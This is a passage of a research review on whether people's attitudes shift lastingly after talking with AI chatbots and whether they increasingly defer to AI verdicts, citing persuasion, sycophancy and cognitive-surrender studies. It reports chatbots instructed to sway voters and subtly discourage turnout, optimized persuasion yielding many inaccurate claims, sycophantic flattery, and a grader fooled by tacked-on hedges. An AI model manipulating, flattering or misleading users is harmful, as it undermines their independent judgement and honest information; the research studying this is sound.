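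This method can find persistence where there is none. Suppose a woman is evenly split between the candidates but moves the slider carelessly and records 46 instead of 50. The conversation doesn't change her mind, so she answers 50 afterwards and 50 again six weeks later. She appears to have moved 4 points and kept the whole change. Lin and colleagues adjust for people's first answers, but this only partly solves the problem. Among people who first answer 46, those who answer 50 a few minutes later are more likely to have been at 50 all along, so they will tend to give the same answer at the follow-up. The simulations that Lin and colleagues use to defend the method assume that first answers contain no such errors.

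Comparing the two groups is more reliable, because Lin and colleagues assigned people to them at random. By that comparison, 26 per cent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Since the immediate effect averaged about 3 points on a 100-point scale, either method gives a lasting shift of roughly one point or less.

The evidence on voting intentions is slightly better. At the follow-up, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were still about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump model. There was no such difference in intentions to vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and one positive result out of two could easily be luck.

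*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the file of referees' reports on the paper, raises other doubts. One referee questioned whether a shift of two or three points would matter in a national election, where voters hear many competing messages, and noted that nobody had measured behaviour such as voting or donating. The same referee suspected that people willing to talk to a chatbot for several minutes might be unusually open to its arguments. Another pointed out that a committed supporter can move from 100 to 98 and remain committed, and asked how many people had changed sides.

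### Longer and disguised follow-ups

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer. Participants discussed legal markets for kidneys or free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that used one of four approaches: arguing from consequences, arguing from moral rules, appealing to emotion or telling a story. All four shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a detectable effect, although the average change across all four approaches was still present at 18 weeks.

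The thesis found no interaction between the type of argument and its persuasiveness, so it doesn't show that stories have more lasting effects than arguments. An effect can be statistically significant for one approach and fall just short for another even when the two hardly differ. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. Amina can still explain the argument that changed her mind about assisted dying. Many people whose views have changed may be unable to do that, so a lasting change needn't mean that someone has made an argument their own. They haven't necessarily deferred either, since people also forget where they read things they had good reason to believe.

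In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) ran an experiment with 811 Americans who were for or against supporting Ukraine. For six minutes, they talked either to a chatbot that tried to move them to the middle of a seven-point scale or to one that discussed the issue without trying to change their minds. Participants who recognise a follow-up survey may repeat the answer they think the researcher wants, so Walter sent the follow-up from a different account, changed its layout and colours, and hid the important question among unrelated ones.

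The persuasive chatbot brought people about 0.4 points closer to the middle than the control chatbot did. The effect was still statistically significant 29 days later, when 70 per cent of participants returned. This is good evidence that the change wasn't only politeness towards the researcher. However, Walter had instructed the control chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so some of the gap may exist because it discouraged people from reconsidering. Most people in both groups didn't change their answer.

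Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared a chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar for changing someone's mind, and with a page of written arguments. All three appeared to bring people closer to the middle, with no significant difference between them. The experiment had no control group and excluded everyone who began in the middle, so some of the apparent movement may be regression to the mean. The comparison between the three methods is still fair, and it gives little reason to think that people treated the AI as a special source. Walter did not find the advantage for conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues did, but with fewer than 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

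### Losing confidence without changing sides

People can also become less sure of a view without abandoning it. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 reinforce, challenge or neutrally discuss participants' opinions on issues such as housing and immigration. Challenging an opinion reduced participants' confidence in it by about 4 percentage points, and the reduction persisted 10 to 21 days later. Reinforcing an opinion had a less reliable effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* appears to describe the same experiment and reports no evidence of strengthening.

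One possible reason is that people who already feel strongly about an issue have little room to become more confident. If so, the asymmetry reflects their starting point on the scale rather than anything particular to AI.

The result is still a problem for Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, in which people grow more certain as an AI repeats their own opinions. GPT-4 was meant to support people's opinions here, but their confidence hardly rose. The conversations showed no sign of lock-in beginning, though three rounds are a weak test of a process that may take years.

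Losing confidence in a view isn't the same as deferring to GPT-4. Someone who becomes less sure that rent controls work after talking to it may read about the subject, ask another person or stop thinking about it. Asking GPT-4 what to believe would be closer to deference, but the experiment didn't measure what people did with their doubts.

### Conspiracy theories, television adverts and canvassers

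In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported a much more durable effect. In their experiment, a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the reduction hadn't faded two months later. The immediate effect was similar in size to those Lin and colleagues later found in Canada and Poland.

The difference in persistence may depend on what people hear afterwards. Someone who learns why a building can collapse without explosives has an answer to a specific claim, and may not hear that claim again for months. A voter who warms to a candidate will probably see an attack on him the same evening. The share of a political conversation's effect that lasts would then reflect how many opposing messages the person hears, as well as how deeply the conversation affected them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differ in their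 topics and in how they measured belief.

Human campaigners have had both short-lived and lasting effects. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber and colleagues (2011) varied when and how heavily a candidate for governor advertised in different areas. The adverts strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects soon faded. By comparison, a shift that is still a third of its original size after a month is durable.

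The effects of deep canvassing last longer. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks voters about their own experiences and listens before making a case. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that a single doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. When Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to imitate deep canvassing, the models were less persuasive than when they were given no particular strategy. A chatbot may be unable to reproduce whatever makes the method work in person, though an approach with a smaller immediate effect could still have a longer-lasting one.

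The canvassers changed voters' attitudes for months without gaining any authority over them. The voters didn't know the canvassers, probably never saw them again, and had no reason to ask their opinion on anything else.

### If the conversations continue

Unlike a canvasser, a chatbot is available every day, so its effects could accumulate. Suppose each conversation shifts a person's attitude by e points, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next conversation. After two conversations the total shift is e + re, and after three it is e + re + r²e. With more conversations, the total approaches e/(1 − r).

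If each conversation shifts a person's attitude by e points and 40 per cent of that shift survives after 30 days, the total effect of monthly conversations levels off at about 1.7e. With weekly conversations, it levels off at about 5.2e, and she gets nine-tenths of the way there in 11 weeks. The weekly figure assumes that the effect fades at a steady rate, so that just under 81 per cent survives each week. If e is 3 points, as in the American election experiment, monthly conversations would eventually move her by 5 points and weekly ones by about 16. If e is 9 points, as for GPT-4o in Britain, the totals would be 15 and 47.

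This illustration makes four unrealistic assumptions: every conversation has the same effect, they all push in the same direction, she never reaches the end of the scale, and she hears no rival messages. For example, the fifth conversation about rent control will probably contain fewer new facts than the first, and someone who begins at 70 on a 100-point scale can't move up by 47.

The total also depends on the assumption that the effect fades at a steady rate. Measurements taken immediately and after a month can't show what happened in between. If 60 per cent of the effect disappeared within a few days and the rest never faded, each conversation would add a permanent 0.4e. The total would then keep growing, and would exceed 20e after a year of weekly conversations. The Waterloo thesis found some change after 18 weeks, which is consistent with a lasting remainder. On the other hand, a steady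 rate of fading that leaves 40 per cent after 30 days would leave about 65 per cent after two weeks, which is between the 59 and 74 per cent that Lyu and colleagues found for moral judgements.

But influence can accumulate without the chatbot gaining authority. In the main calculation, the woman responds to her fiftieth conversation exactly as she did to her first. If influence were becoming authority, she would accept more of what the chatbot tells her over time, which would raise e, or become less willing to listen to anyone else, which would raise r. Researchers would have to follow the same people through many conversations to detect either change. Walter acknowledges that we can learn little about repeated exposure from single short conversations, and the same limitation applies to the other political experiments.

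### Persuaders and everyday assistants

The calculation assumes that every conversation pushes the same way, which fits a chatbot built to persuade better than an ordinary one. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a position to defend. Everyday users choose the subject, can change it, and may ask for both sides. A sycophantic chatbot will push users towards whatever they already think, so two users with opposite views will move in opposite directions. Applying the experimental effects to everyday use would therefore probably exaggerate how far chatbots move public opinion in one direction.

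There are also reasons to expect the opposite. People may be more guarded with a chatbot that is obviously arguing for a candidate than with one that seems only to be answering a question. In Walter's first experiment, participants trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the one that didn't try to persuade them. An ordinary assistant with a slight slant might be less persuasive in each conversation but meet less resistance. Shu and Karell (2026) studied a case closer to this, AI-written summaries of historical events in which a slant appears without anyone asking for it. A consistent slant would also push large numbers of users in the same direction.

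A company or government could also configure an assistant to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective models, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all the conditions they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the combination would move them by 26.1 points. About 30 per cent of the model's factual claims would also be inaccurate. Whoever controls the model therefore partly decides the size of e, and users may not know when that decision changes.

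### Following the evidence or following the AI

None of these experiments shows that people deferred to an AI. The models gave reasons for their advice, and the researchers didn't test the effect of advice without reasons. Lin and colleagues randomly varied which candidate the model supported, and people's preferences shifted in the same direction. But the model argued for its candidate in each case, so either persuasion or deference could explain the result.

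Some evidence suggests that the content of the AI's arguments mattered. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some models to argue without facts or evidence. Talking to a model that argued for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when the model could use facts, but by only 2.5 when it couldn't. If people had simply been deferring to the AI, the weaker arguments should have persuaded them just as much. One referee objected that the instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, so the lack of facts may not fully explain the smaller effect. The restriction also made no clear difference to intentions to vote for Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney.

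In the moral dilemmas, by contrast, people accepted ChatGPT's answers as readily without an argument as with one. A voter usually has a preference already and isn't looking for a way out of a dilemma, so an unexplained recommendation gives her little reason to change her mind.

However, people who are persuaded by facts may still defer to the model on the narrower question of what the facts are. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information. Nobody could check that many in nine minutes, and only 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A participant who weighs these claims carefully is judging the policy for herself, but she is trusting the model about what the policy does. If she did this regularly, the model could gain authority over her factual beliefs while she still thought of her politics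 as her own.

The closest thing to a test of obedience comes from the American experiment. Besides arguing for a candidate, each model had instructions to encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The encouragement slightly raised people's stated likelihood of voting, by about 2.5 points. The discouragement did not lower it among either Harris or Trump supporters. The models also had instructions to be subtle, so they may never have told anyone outright to stay at home. But most of the people they tried to discourage had said they were certain to vote, so their answers had plenty of room to fall, and the same conversations did make some of them like the opposing candidate more.

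## Do people increasingly hand their judgements to AI?

Usage records can show whether people return to a chatbot by choice, which the persuasion experiments did not establish. The records also show whether people ask for a verdict or for help in reaching one. If influence grows into authority, requests for verdicts should become more common as people get used to AI.

### Requests for verdicts and requests for help

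Cheng and colleagues sorted messages to chatbots by how much of the judgement the user leaves to the AI. They distinguished four tasks, and in each the user can treat the chatbot as an oracle or give it a more modest role. The invented examples in the table show how Daniel, the restaurant owner, might word each request.

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is the waiter late because he resents me?" | Contextualiser: "What might explain his lateness?" |
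| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Was it unfair to dock his pay?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see the fine?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I sack him?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write him a warning." | Editor: "Make my warning shorter." |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each message to one of these eight roles or to none. Two people independently labelled a sample of 219 messages, and the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The two people's agreement had a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but careful readers would still classify many messages differently.

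The oracle roles cover more than verdicts on personal and moral questions. A sick student who asks AI to write an email requesting an extension counts as an oracle user, although she has already decided what she wants. So does someone who asks for a plan for the evening. The Evaluator role comes closest to moral judgement.

The wording of a question is also a poor guide to what the person will do with the answer. In each of two public collections of conversations, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, Cheng and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the questions about understanding people or judging conduct took the oracle form. But people also ask a friend "Was I unfair?" when they want to talk something through, and asking her to list the relevant considerations would sound odd. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture whether an answer changed what anyone believed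 or did.

### Four years of donated conversations

The best evidence of a trend comes from 52 American adults who ran their ChatGPT or Claude histories through an analysis tool and gave researchers only the tool's labels, not the conversations. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Cheng and colleagues found that the share of oracle messages rose steadily across three-month periods (r = 0.80). Decision-maker and Interpreter requests increased most clearly, while requests for options, the Strategist role, became less common. The growth therefore seems to be more in questions about what to do and what other people mean than in questions about what is right.

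A correlation of 0.80 means that the shares lie fairly close to a rising line, but it doesn't show how steep the line is. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent could produce the same correlation as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent.

The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who began the recruitment survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had already had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. Of those, 52 finished. If a habit of asking for verdicts develops, it should appear in committed users like these, but their records can't show how common it is in the population.

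The trend is also hard to interpret because it pools everyone's messages. Suppose Priya has used ChatGPT since 2023 to polish her own emails, and Tom, who starts in 2025, asks it what to do from his first day. The pooled share of oracle messages would jump in 2025 even though neither had changed how they used it. Cheng and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate changes in people's behaviour from changes in the models and in who uses them. A more direct test of whether influence becomes authority would follow each user from their first month.

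The trends in WildChat are weaker. Cheng and colleagues analysed 60,376 of its messages from February 2023 to May 2024. Interpreter and Evaluator requests both rose as a share of the personal questions (r = 0.55, p = 0.04). If nothing were changing, testing eight roles would still produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time. A role's share of the personal questions can also rise just because people ask for options less often. When Cheng and colleagues measured each role as a share of all messages, including requests for code and stories, only the rise in Interpreter requests remained significant.

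ThoughtTrace dates from 2026 and covers too short a period to show a trend, but it allows comparisons between users. People who used AI at least weekly made more oracle requests than people who didn't use it regularly. They may have learned from experience to ask for verdicts, or people who like being told what to do may use AI more. Users under 34 also made more oracle requests than older ones. The donated histories showed a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

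### Misjudging one's own use

Before uploading their histories, the donors ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked Decision-maker fourth, although it was the most common, and Deliberator second, although it was the second least common. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study similarly believed that ChatGPT's advice had not affected their judgement. Surveys of how people use AI will probably understate how often they ask it for verdicts.

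The tool then showed donors their own record, and 35 of them expressed surprise. Asked about their AI use in general, 23 said they used it more than they wanted, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. Six leaned towards having an AI tell them what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two.

These answers may partly reflect how the tool presented the results. Cheng and colleagues avoided mentioning any harms, but the tool labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". Few adults would readily admit to preferring the first. Nineteen donors said they intended to rely less on AI as an oracle, but nobody checked whether they did.

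One donor described asking AI to make decisions during periods of stress and going back to working things out alone when life returned to normal. If that is typical, deference depends on circumstances and will fall when a crisis ends, rather than growing steadily. Another donor said that asking for help in thinking had "never felt like an option", which sounds more like a settled habit.

### What prompts people to ask for a verdict

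In a preregistered experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a work or relationship decision they were unsure about. All of them talked to an AI, but some believed it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20 per cent of the messages from participants who knew they were talking to an AI, and 11 per cent from those who thought they were talking to a person.

Part of this gap may have come from the replies, because an AI that pretends to be an ordinary person writes differently. The supposed human was also a stranger with no known expertise, so participants might have asked a sister or a priest for a verdict as readily as they asked the AI. Even so, just over half of participants asked the stranger for a verdict at least once, compared with 65 per cent who asked the AI. To some extent, people are asking AI for verdicts as they already ask other people, which is what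 those who regard AI as an ordinary influence would expect.

Participants in the AI group had first described AI with a metaphor of their own. An increase of one standard deviation in the metaphor's warmth went with 55 per cent higher odds of making an oracle request. This fits poorly with Keane and Tewari's argument that chatbots gain authority from being inscrutable, like divination. These users seem to have wanted a verdict from something friendly. But Cheng and colleagues didn't vary how warm the AI seemed, so the link may arise because people who seek advice readily think more kindly of advisers.

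A chatbot's behaviour also affects how often people ask it for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed 95,405 messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, challenged them or stayed neutral. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the neutral one. Flattery alone can't explain the difference, because the rate was just as high for the challenging chatbot. The affirming and challenging chatbots both took sides, so people may ask for more verdicts when they find that a chatbot will give them.

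Over the three weeks, oracle use rose significantly with the sycophantic chatbot (r = 0.62) but not with the neutral one (r = 0.40). Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that sycophancy increases oracle use over time. However, each trend covers only 12 sessions, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Moral verdicts in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined replies as well as requests. They used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A conversation has "value judgement distortion potential" when the user delegates moral judgements to the AI, so that its values could override hers. This potential is moderate if she regularly treats the AI as the arbiter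 of right and wrong, and severe if she systematically hands over her moral judgement, for instance by saying that she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

Authority projection means treating the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. In moderate cases, users regularly place its judgement above their own, and in severe cases they submit to it completely. Sharma and colleagues treat authority projection as making distortion more likely, but they don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients often have good reason to defer to doctors.

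Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. This rate is low partly because about 40 per cent of the conversations were about software. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The share of people who defer to AI can also be much higher than the share of conversations in which they do so. If ten people each have 200 conversations a year with a chatbot, and one of them lets it settle her hardest moral question of the year in a single conversation, then one user in ten has deferred on something important, though this happened in only one conversation in 2,000.

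In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, such as whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude answered firmly and they seldom objected. This pattern usually stayed much the same throughout a conversation, whereas distorted beliefs about reality tended to grow more elaborate. Sharma and colleagues couldn't connect one conversation with the same user's next, so this stability is only weak evidence about whether authority grows.

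Their measure of authority projection is less trustworthy. In the most common pattern, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. But in the next most common, users placed themselves above Claude and made it call them "Master", which is the opposite of what the measure was meant to detect. Some of the other cases involved role play, and a person who calls a chatbot her owner in a game may still ignore its opinion of her job.

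The people who rely on AI most may have the least competing advice, which bears on the claim that other advisers limit a chatbot's influence. In conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, roughly a quarter of the users appeared to have nobody else to turn to, because other support was absent or they had rejected it. Most had some support but described gaps in it.

### A rise in the feedback data

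Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the most personal subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase.

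But people choose which conversations to rate, and their reasons may change. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 rated conversations show distortion potential, and 200 of the others are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the proportion rises from 4 to 5 per cent even though nobody has become more deferential. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and others, such as users becoming more willing to disclose their troubles. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases to explain it fully.

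Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with distortion potential, but each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more reticent reply. The ratings therefore don't show that users prefer verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of reply directly by showing 200 people oracle-like answers beside answers that left more of the judgement to the user. The participants preferred the oracle-like answers at first, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

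### Why regret is hard to find

Besides the potential for distortion, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that distortion had happened, which they call actualised distortion. In the December sample they found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them and that they regretted sending it. The researchers found no cases of actualised distortion in value judgements.

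This absence is weak evidence, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A user who sends a message and gets a furious reply has a reason to return and complain. A changed moral judgement seldom gives the user such a reason, and the more fully the chatbot's verdict has replaced the user's own, the less likely the user is to regret it. If Daniel came to believe, on a chatbot's word alone, that lateness deserves a fine, he would regard this as his own opinion and have nothing to report.

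The classifier marked some conversations in the older feedback data as actualised value judgement distortion, so such cases do occur, at least among conversations that people choose to rate. Users rated the marked conversations well below average, which is unsurprising because the classifier relied partly on expressions of regret.

### Following advice over days and weeks

Controlled trials can separate a chatbot's effect from the habits people bring to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Acting on advice is closer to obedience than moving a slider on a questionnaire, though some of these people may only have done what they already intended. Sharma and colleagues add that the trial found no discernible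 long-term benefit to well-being. Well-being isn't the only reason to take advice, but if following a source makes people no better off, those who think deference to it is justified must show some other way in which it helps people act on the reasons they have.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose messages Cheng and colleagues reanalysed. The trial assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, mostly unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week they said how inclined they were to ask the chatbot for personal advice, and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family.

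Friends and family stayed slightly ahead of the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). Of the factors the researchers examined, feeling understood explained the most of this difference, while greater certainty didn't help explain it. People who turn to a chatbot because it understands them may want company or approval more than a ruling.

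The difference appeared early and persisted, which fits a habit that levels off better than one that keeps growing. Participants in the sycophantic group also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, but these didn't strengthen over the three weeks. Of the participants' reactions to the conversations, only feeling understood increased. However, three weeks is short, and the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

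Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether chatbots displace conversation with other people, as the case for growing authority requires. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants feel more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that making themselves understood by the person they normally confide in would take more effort. Over three weeks, participants in the sycophantic group became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those in the neutral group, but spent just as much time with others. The researchers did not measure how often people sought advice, so participants may have talked to their friends about other things.

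A sycophantic chatbot can affect moral conduct without having any authority. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cheng (*Science*, 2026) in which discussing a personal conflict with such a chatbot made people less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. If the chatbot told them what they wanted to hear, they were hardly submitting to its judgement. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one didn't lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The results may differ because reluctance to apologise doesn't depend on blame, or because some of the effect in the earlier experiment came from the chatbot it used for comparison.

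### Memory, familiarity and attachment

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot that remembers its users is more likely to become an authority for them, as a family doctor does. In the study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them.

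Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. Over time, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. At the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the group whose chatbot had no information about them. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

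The growing willingness to take advice is some of the most direct evidence that experience increases deference. It conflicts with the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which participants' intentions stayed flat. The studies used different chatbots and questions, but both results could also be true of the same people if their willingness to take advice rises over the first few days and then levels off. Akbulut and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the advice from day to day, so participants may have learned to defer or only that the chatbot gave sensible advice.

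After five days, participants were more comfortable asking an AI for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had a profile of them. Because every group used AI, the trial can't show whether the conversations caused these falls.

A longer trial found that people can keep wanting a chatbot while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship, for example by joking, simulating emotion or disclosing things about itself.

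At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. But the relationship-seeking versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. In 23 per cent of participants, sadness increased while liking declined. This complicates the idea that Daniel keeps returning because following the advice feels good, since he might keep returning after the pleasure has faded.

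People can miss a chatbot without deferring to it, however, and the effects on reliance were smaller. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on its advice or used its information. The relationship-seeking versions raised reliance by 2.7 points. The topic made a larger difference. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. This widening gap could be an early sign of growing authority, but it could also appear if the political group lost interest.

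### Written rules and trained behaviour

Developers could try to stop models from taking over users' judgements. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how each company wants its models to behave. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often generate training examples from such documents, but that human feedback is still central to training. Ratings from people who like being given an answer could therefore weaken the effect of a written rule that protected users' judgement.

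Developers train a preference model to predict which answers people will favour, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model, designed to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, would favour answers that encourage dependence. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts that invited it to take over a judgement or confirm a doubtful belief, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to encourage such dependence as the average answer, so training on these scores would neither fix the problem nor make it much worse.

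The test also showed that it is hard to check whether models comply with any such rule. Another AI graded the answers, and it sometimes passed one and failed another that gave identical advice, because only the first added a phrase such as "but you know best". Daniel would be no less likely to follow a verdict that ended this way. A developer could score well on a similar test by having its model add such a phrase to every answer.

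Cheng and colleagues reused questions that had originally drawn oracle-like answers and found that several models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. When not told what the user wanted, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed about half the time that it was a fast answer, whereas smaller open models assumed this in at most 8 per cent of cases. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this assumption helps to explain why the larger models give more verdicts.

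Restraint has a drawback for the developer, because the changes that reduced verdicts most also produced the answers that an automated scorer rated lowest for quality. Users may also prefer less restrained answers, at least in the short term. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

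## Can people still judge for themselves and overrule the AI?

Daniel could ask his chatbot for a verdict every day and still judge for himself, as long as he rejected the bad ones. Usage records seldom show whether people do this, because they don't include what a user would have decided alone. Researchers can find out by giving some people wrong advice and comparing their answers with those of people who get no advice. They can then take the AI away and see whether people judge as well as those who never had it. Most of these experiments use puzzles, trivia or medical images, which have right answers, so researchers can tell when someone should have overruled the AI.

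### Wrong answers to simple puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10p, but many people first think it costs 20p. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such puzzles; 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

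Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was correct and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a limited task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem.

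Cognitive surrender resembles preemption, but preemption as Raz describes it can be a considered policy. Helen, the housing officer, might stop second-guessing her office's system because she has compared its decisions with her own on a hundred files. The participants had no such record.

The figure of 79.8 per cent also overstates how obedient people were. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the mistake that the puzzle invites, and people working alone solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, so many of those who followed the wrong advice would have gone wrong without it. A better measure is how many fewer puzzles people solved because of the advice. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it solved 31.5 per cent, about 14 percentage points fewer than those working alone. They had consulted it on about 53 per cent of these puzzles. If it affected only the people who consulted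 it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per hundred consultations. People accepted the wrong answer in about 80 of every hundred consultations, and in most of those cases they would probably have been wrong anyway.

Losing 27 correct answers in a hundred is still a large effect, and participants didn't seem to notice it. Participants with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without one, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

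### Pay and feedback

People may have accepted wrong answers because nothing depended on getting the puzzles right. In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them straight away whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

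However, pay and feedback also improved people's own reasoning. Each participant attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64.2 per cent of the paid group got it right, compared with 42.4 per cent of the unpaid group. When the chatbot gave wrong advice, the paid group solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles and the unpaid group 30.7 per cent. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the paid group and 12 in the unpaid group. These estimates are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that pay and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

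Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, which matters for moral advice. Daniel's business partner could give him a reason to think harder about the waiter, for example by asking him to defend the fine at a staff meeting, but nobody could tell him a few seconds after his decision that the fine was the wrong answer. If it was the feedback that made participants reject more bad advice, little could replace it for moral questions.

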